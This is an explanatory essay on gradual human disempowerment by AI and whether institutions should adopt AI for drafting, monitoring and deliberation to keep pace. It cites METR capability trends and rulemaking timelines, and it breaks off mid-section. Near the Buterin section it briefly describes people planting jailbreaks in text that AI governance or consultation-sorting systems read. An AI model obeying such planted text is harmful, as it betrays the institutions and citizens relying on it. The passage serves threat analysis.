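# Using AI to speed up institutions so that they can resist disempowerment by AI

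## What is gradual disempowerment, and why does the speed of institutions matter to it?

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with people deliberately misusing AI and AI systems abruptly turning on their makers, the two dangers that dominate writing on catastrophic risk from AI. People may end up with little say over how things go even if every AI system does roughly what its owner asked.

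### Why markets, states and cultures serve people at all

Markets, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, though far from all of it, and Kulveit and colleagues offer two reasons why. First, people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Second, the systems cannot run without people, so those in charge have a reason to keep the population fed, educated and reasonably content even when nobody is making demands. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason probably matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society that could run without people.

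Their example for the economy is a cup of coffee, which farmers, hauliers and baristas supply out of self-interest because customers have money. Customers have money mainly because they do work that someone will pay for. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has been about 60% of GDP for over a century.

Governments depend on people too. They need taxpayers, soldiers, clerks, and citizens who usually obey the law without police supervision. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the social scientist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance drove states towards more inclusive institutions. A country that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to open schools and extend political rights. Autocrats face a weaker form of the same pressure, since they need people to staff the secret police.

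Songs, creeds and other parts of culture survive only if people take them up and pass them on, and a creed that wrecked the community holding it tended to disappear with that community. This limited the harm culture could do, though it never made culture benign.

AI could loosen all of these ties. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to the work that remained. AI that can also do the remaining work leaves people fewer places to move to. If AI comes to do most paid work, wages will no longer be the main source of household income, and governments will draw their revenue from AI profits. AI could also do much of the work of police forces and armies, and produce or select most of what people read and watch. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not, and governments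 competing with each other face similar pressure.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and history, not from measurements of a loss already under way. The steady 60% labour share shows how much the economy has relied on people, but not that this reliance had begun to weaken. Their nearest real case is the "rentier state", a country whose government lives on oil or similar income and so has little need to tax its citizens, who in turn have less influence over it. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, though it also kept taxing its citizens heavily. If anything, its history suggests that it matters whether the institutions or the money came first.

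### One company, once round the loop

Suppose an insurance company pays 1,000 claims handlers 50,000 a year each. Its wage bill is 50 million, and the government taxes those wages at 30%, collecting 15 million. The company then buys an AI system for 5 million a year and dismisses 900 of the handlers. It saves 45 million in wages, so its profit rises by 40 million.

The treasury loses 13.5 million in wage taxes. A 25% tax on profits recovers 10 million of that, and taxing the new profit at about 34% would recover all of it, so the public budget can survive. But the government had a financial reason to look after the skills and health of the 900 people who paid those wage taxes, and one company now pays in their place.

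The workers' bargaining power shrinks at the same time. When 1,000 handlers went on strike, claims stopped. The remaining 100 cannot stop much, and they know that the company could replace them too. The company, meanwhile, has 40 million more a year and a new reason to spend some of it on politics, because a rule requiring a human to review every refused claim would reduce the saving. It lobbies against the rule, and may also advertise to persuade customers that automated claims are modern and the old way is wasteful. If the rule fails, rival insurers that had held back automate too, so insurers have more money and face fewer workers in the next round.

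If only one company goes through this, the harm is limited. Most of the 900 find other jobs, as people did in earlier waves of automation, and keep paying taxes and union dues. The argument holds only if AI can do those other jobs too. Someone could accept every step in the insurance story and still reject the conclusion because they expect new kinds of human work to keep appearing.

The dismissed handlers can still vote, but an elected government may not protect them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture influence one another whether or not that influence serves people. A government can restrain a company, but a company can also spend money to influence the government, as the tobacco industry did for decades while also working to shape public attitudes. A government that does step in may only move the problem. If it taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income,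 nobody starves, but people now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect losses in one domain to speed up losses in the others.

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two possible outcomes. In the milder one, which it calls relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but can no longer understand or steer the systems they live under. In the other, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities, and human extinction could plausibly follow, according to the paper. That last step is the most speculative part of the argument, but the earlier steps do not depend on it, and a reader who doubts it may still find the milder outcome worth preventing.

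### Where institutions come in

People could interrupt the loop in the insurance story at several points, but they would need an institution each time. A union can bargain over how the company introduces the system and who shares in the savings. A legislature can tax the new profit, limit lobbying or require human review. A regulator can check whether the system refuses valid claims, and a court can order the company to pay when it does.

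All of these have an unannounced deadline. The union has to bargain while a strike would still hurt. The legislature has to require human review before the insurers dismiss the people who know how to review claims, because afterwards the companies can truthfully say they have no one to do it. If a court takes five years to rule on one refused claim, the whole industry may have adopted the practice by then.

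Regulatory delay also contributes directly to disempowerment. Employers must meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for human workers, while AI systems, in the view of Kulveit and colleagues in early 2025, carried few equivalent costs. As long as that difference lasts, employers have a reason to replace people with AI.

### The pacing problem

Well before anyone wrote about gradual disempowerment, lawyers and ethicists were worrying about the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law and ethics that should govern it. The standard source is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a book edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant describes how technology is speeding up while legislatures,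 agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

In one of Marchant's examples, the US Congress wrote clean-air requirements around a particular ozone standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically. Once the agency revised it, enforcing the requirements as written would have been absurd. Anyone who expected scientific knowledge to advance could have foreseen this. The problem was partly slowness and partly that Congress had legislated as if the facts would not change.

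Delay in making law matters most when a technology has become "locked in". Andrew Askland uses the term in his introduction to the book for the stage at which other businesses and technologies have grown up around a technology, making it difficult or impossible to change. Acting early has its own problem, which David Collingridge described in 1980 and is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the dilemma to AI. It adds that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, which people often leave out. He wanted forms of governance that adjust as evidence comes in.

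Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers who rush to regulate a new technology usually make things worse, because they cannot know how it will develop and the largest companies end up shaping the rules. He prefers to rely on general law, such as liability for harm, contract and fraud, which judges extend case by case. His best example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to target hackers. A 1996 amendment extended it to practically any computer on the internet. Employers then began to use it in workplace disputes, and prosecutors could treat almost any unwelcome conduct on a computer as a crime, until the Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021.

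Dickinson's warning about hasty statutes is fair, and it applies to anyone who wants institutions to move faster. But Dickinson is not discussing gradual disempowerment, and general law is less help against that. Courts that work case by case need a plaintiff who has suffered a legal wrong. The insurance company in the example may have broken no contract and deceived no one, and the same could be true of every company that follows it. A policyholder whose claim was wrongly refused has a case, but it is much harder to say who could sue over a tax base that has moved from wages to profits.

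Gradual disempowerment also makes delay more serious than older writing on the pacing problem supposed. In most of the cases that Marchant and colleagues had in mind, a legislature that acts ten years late has the same powers as before, although some harm has already happened and fixing the problem costs more. In the insurance example, delay reduces the ability to act. The union that waits has fewer members and a weaker strike threat, and the legislature that waits faces a richer lobby and draws more of its revenue from the companies it would have to restrain. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, institutions have a limited period in which acting is both possible and reasonably easy, and nobody can say in advance how long it is.

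### Drafting, monitoring and deliberation

One response is for institutions to use AI themselves. Three uses recur below. *Drafting* means writing legal and official texts, such as bills, regulations, judgments or collective agreements. *Monitoring* means watching for breaches and risks, for instance by searching company filings for signs that an insurer is refusing valid claims. *Deliberation* means helping people discuss a question and reach positions on it. A ministry might use AI to group ten thousand replies to a public consultation by the arguments they make, or a citizens' assembly (a group of residents, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue and make recommendations) might use it to find wording that most members can accept.

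Two further terms describe what can go wrong or needs watching. *Delegation* is handing a task or decision to an agent, human or AI, without fully checking its work. It is not a fault in itself, since no government could work if ministers did not delegate to civil servants. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. The two often occur together but are distinct. An official who knowingly lets software sort the post, and accepts that it will misfile some letters, has delegated without necessarily showing any bias. A judge who reads through an AI-drafted ruling, means to check it, and lets a weak paragraph stand because it looks finished is showing automation bias, even though she has formally kept the decision for herself.

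The proposal is to give legislatures, regulators, courts, unions and citizens' assemblies AI tools for these three uses, so that they can act before changes like the insurer's become permanent. Kulveit and colleagues list a similar aim, faster democratic processes, among their own remedies. The worry is that institutions that come to rely on these tools will hand over to AI the judgement that the proposal's supporters want to protect.

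## How wide is the speed gap, and what makes institutions slow?

The speed gap is the difference between how fast AI and its uses change and how fast institutions can respond. Any comparison of the two speeds is rough, because researchers measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, while auditors measure how many months or years institutions take. Breaking institutions' response time into parts still shows how much of the gap AI tools could plausibly close.

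### How fast AI is improving

The most cited measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed on about half of the software tasks that take an expert two hours.

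In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Growth seems to have sped up, though the estimates depend on which tasks METR includes. Its new set of tasks raised the horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of the older GPT-4 by 57%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart, which is a reasonable round number.

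The time horizons of individual models are less certain than the trend. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried, but that a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

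Some doublings of AI time horizons represent more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost everything in it. METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations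 designed by AI models useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. This matters for courts and regulators because no automatic test can settle whether an insurer was reasonable to refuse a claim.

AI also does less well in ordinary work than on benchmarks. Using internal figures from OpenAI and Google, the writer Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from benchmark scores suggest they could handle tasks 33 and 41 times longer. But performance on real work is improving. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

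AI may also be speeding up its own development. After an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

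### How long rules, laws, lawsuits and contracts take

The best stage-by-stage record of how long US federal rules take is *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. The 16 rules it followed, on matters such as drinking water, aviation and mutual funds, took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen.

An agency first decides that it needs a rule, gathers information and gets approval from its managers. Officials told GAO that this work has no fixed length and sometimes makes up a major part of the process. The agency then drafts the rule, analyses its costs and effects, and publishes a proposal. Before publication, cabinet departments and most other agencies must send significant rules to a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which generally has 90 days to review them. After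 publication, the public can comment. The agency answers the comments, revises the text, goes through review again and publishes the final rule. GAO's figures for the 16 rules average about 2.6 years from the start to the proposal and 1.6 years from the proposal to the final rule. According to a newer GAO audit, *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a major rule, roughly one with large economic effects, generally cannot take effect for another 60 days.

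The 16 rules are old and do not represent all agencies. The four from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and does not go through OIRA review, took just over a year on average, while those from the Food and Drug Administration took seven years. Other studies report shorter times, partly because they start counting later. A study by the campaign group Public Citizen, described in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), found that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years from their first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking*, which covers the aviation regulator's rules from 1995 to 2000, found a median of 2.5 years. But for a quarter of the rules that Congress had ordered, the regulator took at least five years to start.

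Writing can be a small part of the time it takes to make a rule. In May 2025 the US Department of Transportation (2026) proposed restoring procedures that it had repealed in 2021, so much of the text already existed. It received 18 comments, most of them supportive, by the deadline of 16 June, but it did not publish the final rule until 27 April 2026, more than ten months later. Reading the comments cannot explain most of that wait, which probably came from internal review and competing priorities. The department's 30-day target for drafting would do little to shorten it.

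Laws can take even longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. National governments agreed on their joint position in December 2022, the European Parliament agreed on its own in June 2023, and the two reached a deal that December. Both gave final approval in spring 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, about 39 months after the proposal.

The EU passed the AI Act 39 months after it was proposed, and most of its duties were set to start later. The bans on certain uses applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select staff, were due in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amending law, which took about eight months to pass, has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, largely because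 the technical standards that companies need were not ready. If the new dates hold, the high-risk duties will begin 79 and 87 months after the Act was proposed.

Some of the time the EU spent on the AI Act improved the law. The Commission's proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, in November 2022. Parliament and the national governments added duties for these models during the negotiations. If the EU had moved faster, it might have passed a law that needed major amendment within a year or two.

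The figures here for court cases and collective agreements are rough. The typical civil case in a US federal court ends within about a year, usually because the parties settle or a judge dismisses the claim. Cases that reach trial often take two to three years, and an appeal can add nearly another year. A newly recognised union in the United States commonly takes more than a year to reach its first contract. Contracts often run for three years, so a union that fails to bargain over AI in one round may wait that long for its next good opportunity.

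### How far governments already use AI

Most US federal agencies must publish lists of the ways they use AI. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings, counts 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, when 41 agencies reported. The growth is probably real but overstated, since clearer reporting instructions explain some of it and a few agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI. The Defense Department does not have to report.

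Nearly 60% of the AI uses with a reported status were still pilots or otherwise not yet deployed. Large agencies accounted for 76% of all uses, while the 11 small agencies that took part listed 60. Outside contractors had helped build 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies disclosed the origin. These figures cover only the public side of the adoption gap that supporters of faster adoption want to close, and they don't measure whether any official procedure got shorter.

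### Where the time goes

The delays above have many causes, and AI could remove some of them without harming anyone. Friction here means time that could be cut without anyone losing a chance to object, check or bargain. Most stages include both friction, such as a draft sitting unread in an inbox, and time that people need, such as a month in which small businesses can explain what a rule would cost them.

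| Part of the delay | Pure friction | What the rest protects or achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Formatting, cross-references, repeated redrafting | Drafters find gaps and contradictions |
| Analysis | Searching for data, repeating similar calculations | Officials learn who pays and who benefits |
| Consultation | Sorting and summarising comments | Affected people can object before a decision |
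| Negotiation | Scheduling, exchanging texts | Parties with different interests reach a deal |
| Votes | Waiting for a place on the calendar | Elected members take responsibility |
| Review | Queues between offices | Someone else catches mistakes and conflicts |
| Litigation | Backlogs, collecting documents | Each side can present evidence and appeal |
| Procurement | Repeated forms and security checks | The public gets protection from waste and favouritism |
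| Enforcement | Too few inspectors, slow record searches | Companies get time to comply and a chance to answer accusations |

Writing looks like the stage with the most avoidable delay, and it is also where current AI tools are strongest. Negotiation has the least avoidable delay. When 27 EU governments disagree about police use of facial recognition, a better-written compromise may help, but some of them still have to give way.

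Review is harder to classify. OIRA examined 12 of GAO's 16 rules, and its reviews led to changes in 10, about half of which included changes to the text of the rule itself. One change cut how long dietary supplement makers must keep product samples from three years to two. Whether this spared the public a needless cost or weakened a safety measure depends on one's view of the rule. Safeguards also help the stronger party. The insurance company in the earlier example could use the comment period, the review and the courts to hold up a rule requiring human review of refused claims.

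Procurement delays also slow the adoption of AI tools. Brookings notes that US agencies begin planning a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Security approval processes are designed for software that rarely changes. Even asking the public for feedback on a tool can require Paperwork Reduction Act approval, which takes six to nine months.

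GAO's 2009 audit only partly supports the idea that accumulated legal requirements make rulemaking slow. Officials said that complying with two older laws, on paperwork and on the effects of rules on small businesses, took significant effort, but most of the 139 major rules that GAO checked had triggered only a handful of the broad requirements. Complexity did not explain most of the variation in how long rules took either.

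### What faster drafting would save

Speeding up one stage helps only in proportion to that stage's share of the total. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the total time that a tool speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule takes 48 months, including 8 months of drafting, and that an AI tool makes drafting 20 times faster. Here p is 8/48, or one sixth, and s is 20. Drafting falls from 8 months to 0.4 and the other 40 months don't change, so the rule takes 40.4 months, a speed-up of about 1.19 times. If drafting were instant, the rule would still take 40 months.

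The gain grows if AI helps with more of the work. Suppose that analysis and the sorting of comments take another 14 months, and that AI makes them three times faster. The total falls to about 31 months, a speed-up of roughly 1.5. But if officials need three extra months to check the AI's output, the total rises to 34. The formula also assumes that the stages follow one another and that faster drafting creates no new work elsewhere. If every agency can draft more rules, OIRA's queue may get longer.

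No one knows the value of p. None of the agencies in GAO's 2009 audit could provide records of staff time spent on individual rules, so the 8 months in the example are a guess. An agency could easily buy a drafting tool and get drafts much sooner without knowing whether it also issues rules sooner.

If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 12 times during the 48-month rule and about 10 times during the 40.4-month one. With METR's slowest doubling time, 196 days, it doubles 7.5 and 6.3 times. With the fastest, 89 days, it doubles 16.4 and 13.8 times. If OIRA spent its full 90 days on the proposal and another 90 on the final text, review alone would take six months, so an agency following normal procedure could not finish a rule within one four-month doubling.

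The comparison is crude and probably makes institutions look worse than they are. Doubling the length of the tasks AI can do does not double the harm it can cause or the number of rules a country needs. A rule requiring insurers to have a person review each refused claim would make as much sense after ten doublings as before. Companies also take time to adopt new models, and regulators can often act under existing laws. The number of doublings matters most for rules that depend on what AI can currently do. For example, a list of tasks considered too difficult to automate could be out of date before it takes effect.

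### When institutions acted fast without AI

US agencies can already skip some stages of rulemaking. They can issue a rule without first asking for comments if they show "good cause", meaning that the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. According to GAO's 2026 audit, agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. In ordinary years they issued between two and ten such rules. During the COVID-19 pandemic they expedited 55 rules in response to it and cited good cause for 41 of them.

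Legal permission and political urgency made this possible. Congress had also told the Small Business Administration to skip the usual notice when it wrote the rules for emergency loans to employers. Agencies mostly postponed consultation, asking for comments on 99% of the interim final rules that GAO examined. These rules take effect first and can be revised afterwards. But people who comment on a rule already in force have less chance to change it, and the COVID-19 rules were less likely than others to include information about their economic effects.

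Rules also take less time when no one objects to them. The Department of Energy issued 11 major rules as direct final rules, which take effect on a set date unless someone objects, and reported no adverse comments on any of them. Officials told GAO in 2009 that rules with a deadline from Congress or a court may also move faster, while other rules wait as staff work on something else.

Regulators would find it hard to use an emergency exception against gradual disempowerment. If an insurer dismisses 900 claims handlers over a few years, no single day looks like an emergency, so a court might reject a regulator's claim that it had no time to consult anyone. A legislature could still set the regulator a deadline, and insurers and unions could agree on a rule in advance.

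## Why do some people want institutions to adopt AI, and does their argument hold?

Several researchers have proposed that public institutions use AI to close part of the speed gap. They give different reasons and worry most about different dangers.

### Vaintrob's case for early adoption

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) makes the most direct case for institutions adopting AI. Lizka Vaintrob works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world can prepare for very advanced AI. She focuses on the US federal government and gives three reasons to close the adoption gap, which is the difference between how much private firms and public institutions use AI.

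One reason for institutions to adopt AI is to increase their capacity. AI may quickly create technically complicated problems, and an agency working at its normal pace may have to act before it understands them. Without better compliance tools, regulators may not notice what AI companies and their systems are doing. Vaintrob compares this with the 2008 financial crisis, which she blames partly on regulators' monitoring failing to keep up as the financial sector grew more complex. Agencies can't build this capacity in the middle of a crisis, because they first have to train staff, vet specialists and update old systems.

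Vaintrob also wants democratic institutions to stay relevant. Companies that use AI well will have more money to spend on politics, and they can use AI to lobby. Power could also shift within government without anyone planning it, if an agency with good AI tools can handle more work and so takes on more responsibilities. The Defense Department accounts for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, though historically for a minority of federal IT spending. The civilian agencies that write most rules are therefore behind in adopting AI.

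Her remaining reason is that slow adoption now may lead to rushed adoption later. After an attack or an embarrassing failure, a government with little experience of AI might install it everywhere within months and skip the testing. By then a few companies may dominate the market, which would weaken the government's bargaining position. The AI systems would also be more capable, so they could do more damage when they fail.

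Some of Vaintrob's evidence for the gap is weak. Private-sector job listings are four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI, but this is partly because private employers offer much higher salaries for such jobs. She also writes that public-sector professionals report using AI less than most Americans. That claim relies on a 2024 survey by Amazon's cloud business, in which 12% of 839 technology managers in government, education, health care and non-profits said their organisation had adopted generative AI. It compares this with a national survey in which 28% of adults used generative AI for work. The first survey measured adoption by organisations, while the second measured use by individuals, many of whom use AI at work before their employer officially adopts it. A gap probably exists, but these surveys do not measure it.

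Vaintrob expects the gap between companies and agencies to widen. Companies that use AI successfully gain money and experience that help them use the next system, while scarce technical staff, old computers and awkward purchasing rules will keep holding agencies back. She adds that if AI improves faster than linearly, an agency that stays a fixed time behind will fall further behind in capability.

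If a ministry always uses AI one year older than what companies use, the difference between the lengths of tasks their AI can do grows as AI improves, but the ratio grows only if the ministry falls further behind or progress speeds up. Suppose that time horizons, the lengths of tasks AI can do, double every four months. They then double three times a year, so the companies' AI can always do tasks eight times as long. If it can do two-hour tasks today, the ministry's can do 15-minute tasks. A year later the figures are 16 hours and 2 hours. The difference has grown from 1.75 hours to 14, but the ratio is still eight. Progress seems to have sped up, and a one-year lag means a ratio of about 3.6 at METR's longest doubling time and about 17 at its shortest. These ratios don't measure how much worse the ministry's work becomes.

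### The risks she lists and what she recommends

Vaintrob does not recommend adopting AI as fast as possible. People who control a government's AI systems could use them to access sensitive data, or quietly build in behaviour that later governments find hard to change. Agencies might sacrifice reliability for efficiency where they shouldn't, for example in military systems that could escalate a conflict. Other countries might treat American adoption as a threat and automate recklessly in response. She also worries that government purchases could speed up AI development, and that growing reliance on AI could weaken oversight of the companies that supply it.

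She therefore rejects a general choice between speeding up and slowing down, and looks first for measures that improve both speed and safety. Agencies could hire technical staff at competitive salaries, organize their data, and rely on each other's security approvals of products. Clear rules about low-risk and high-risk uses would also help, because cautious officials often avoid a tool when they are unsure whether it is allowed.

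She advises keeping safeguards few and strong, because agencies drop burdensome ones when they are short of time, which is when safeguards matter most. She wants the government to test AI systems itself before using them in high-stakes work, and to keep backup systems and qualified people who can take over when an automated system fails.

Vaintrob also considers what to do if government adoption goes badly. If the government never adopts AI on a large scale, she suggests setting up independent auditors and building stronger institutions in countries such as the Netherlands or the UK. If it adopts AI in a panic, she suggests having teams of outside experts ready to join agencies at short notice, with tools and procedures they have already tested.

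### Faster democracy, AI delegates and limits on AI

Kulveit and colleagues have a broader aim and are less confident. They write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and their proposals for strengthening human influence read more like a list of research directions than a programme. They want democratic processes to be faster, more representative and more robust, and AI outputs to be clear enough that people can navigate law and official procedures themselves.

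They also suggest AI delegates, systems that would argue faithfully for a person's interests while keeping up with the competition that is replacing people. In the insurance example, a delegate might compare a policyholder's refusal letter with the contract and join other policyholders' delegates in demanding a review. Kulveit and colleagues do not explain how anyone would check that a delegate was faithful.

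Some people who want institutions to adopt AI also want limits on it. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI autonomy in some fields, and limit how far AI systems can own assets or take part in markets. Taxes on AI revenue could give people an income and pay for human participation in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it, and a country that imposes limits alone may fall behind richer countries whose people have less influence.

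A legislature could adopt both kinds of remedy, but they can conflict. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of legislation as one sign of lost human influence, because people can't exert influence through laws they don't understand. If AI drafting tools lead a parliament to pass longer and more complicated laws, that indicator would worsen even as the parliament worked faster. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that making it easier for people to influence the state is enough by itself, since direct democracy, for example, might leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture.

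### AI as the engine and people as the steering wheel

In a February 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described how people could stay in charge of much faster decisions, with AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. People would make a small number of careful judgements, and AI systems would apply them to a very large number of decisions. Anyone could enter a competing AI system, so that no single AI would be at the centre. A human jury would examine a sample of decisions and reward the systems that came closest to its own view.

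In insurance, for example, a panel of 12 people might study 200 refused claims in depth. Competing AI systems would then judge 200,000 refusals, and the regulator would favour the system that best matched the panel on cases that system had not seen. The panel would set the standard while reviewing only 0.1% of the cases. The method depends on the 200 cases resembling the rest, and on no company learning which cases the panel will examine.

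Buterin has since described a more personal version, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*. Each person would have a private AI model trained on their own writing and stated values. It would vote on routine matters and pass important or unclear ones back to its owner. These models are close to the delegates that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, though Buterin's are for online organisations that run cryptocurrency projects. Their members often face more votes than they can read about, as citizens would if governments consulted them on everything. The design depends on the model recognising which decisions are important. If it misjudges one, it may vote without consulting its owner.

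Buterin is also wary of letting AI make decisions directly. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025) reports his prediction that if an AI system allocates funding, people will plant jailbreaks (text designed to make a model ignore its instructions) wherever the system might read them. A lobby group could similarly hide a jailbreak in its submission to a ministry that uses AI to sort consultation replies.

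*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025) looks beyond government to tools that could reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It covers tools for forecasting and fact-checking, for helping rival groups negotiate and verify agreements, and for addressing specific dangers such as pandemics. Its central claim is that developers can make some useful applications available sooner, perhaps by only weeks or months, and that this could be enough to put a protective tool into use before the danger it addresses arises.

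Suppose that in month 12 insurers get software that refuses valid claims in ways inspectors can't detect, and that auditing software able to detect the refusals would normally arrive in month 15. The refusals would go undetected for three months. If someone brings the auditing software forward by four months, it arrives in month 11 and inspectors can detect the refusals from the start. But if the regulator needs another 18 months to buy and approve the software, inspectors can't use it until month 29. For this reason, Forethought also advises people to join institutions with important functions, such as democratic oversight, and help them automate. It warns that better coordination tools could also help small cliques gain and keep power.

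### A state that is too weak or too strong

Vaintrob mostly worries about a state that can't keep up. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) worry equally about that and about a state that becomes too powerful. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that performs at least as well as the top 10% of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. Séb Krier works at DeepMind, Google's AI company.

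They borrow the idea of the "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their account, liberty survives between a state too weak to keep order or protect rights (the "absent Leviathan") and one strong enough to suppress its citizens (the "despotic Leviathan"). Societies stay in the corridor only while the state and organised citizens grow stronger together, each pushing back against the other.

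Technology can upset that balance. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory work made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, which strengthened ordinary people against elites. Democracies responded with social security and formal collective bargaining. AI could move the balance either way. A government might use it to watch people in great detail, or AI might make private groups so capable that the state loses the authority to govern them.

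They expect change at three levels. AI may take over decisions that individual officials now make with some discretion, such as whether to grant a permit. Whole agencies may then reorganise around automated systems, and how citizens influence government may change too. To keep free societies stable, they recommend technical safeguards, institutions that keep meaningful human oversight, privacy-protecting technology and new forms of citizen participation.

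In *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Bullock describes a dilemma. Bad actors will outmanoeuvre governments that integrate AI too slowly, but governments that move too fast with too few safeguards risk AI surveillance. The word "institutions" can obscure this second risk because it groups police forces with citizens' assemblies as if they shared the same aims.

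### The argument in four premises

None of these writers puts the case in exactly this form, and Kulveit and colleagues would probably reject it as a full solution, but they largely share the following argument:

1. AI and its uses are changing faster than institutions can respond, and people are losing influence as a result.
2. The slowness of institutions is a main cause of their failure to respond.
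3. AI tools can remove much of that slowness.
4. The benefit of removing it is greater than the risk that the tools add.

If all four are true, institutions should adopt AI for drafting, monitoring and deliberation.

### Are institutions losing?

The speeds measured so far support only part of premise 1. People lose influence when companies put AI to use, and Bullock and colleagues stress that this can take a long time, because companies also have old computer systems and too few skilled staff. So institutions have to keep up with the spread of AI through the economy, which is slower than the rate at which the models are improving.

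Governments also have some advantages in adopting AI, since they hold large amounts of data and can afford the one-off cost of adapting a model to their needs. Supporters of adoption answer that much of this data is scattered, badly organised or not digital, which seems right for now. Their forecast that people will lose influence if institutions are slow is plausible, but there is still no direct evidence that this has happened.

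### Is slowness the real obstacle?

Critics of Vaintrob's proposal have argued that governments lack willingness to regulate AI more than they lack competence. They point to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. They consider the bill competently written. Legislators introduced it in February 2024 and passed it that August, which is fast for legislation. Better drafting software would not have prevented Governor Gavin Newsom's veto in September, which followed heavy lobbying from the industry.

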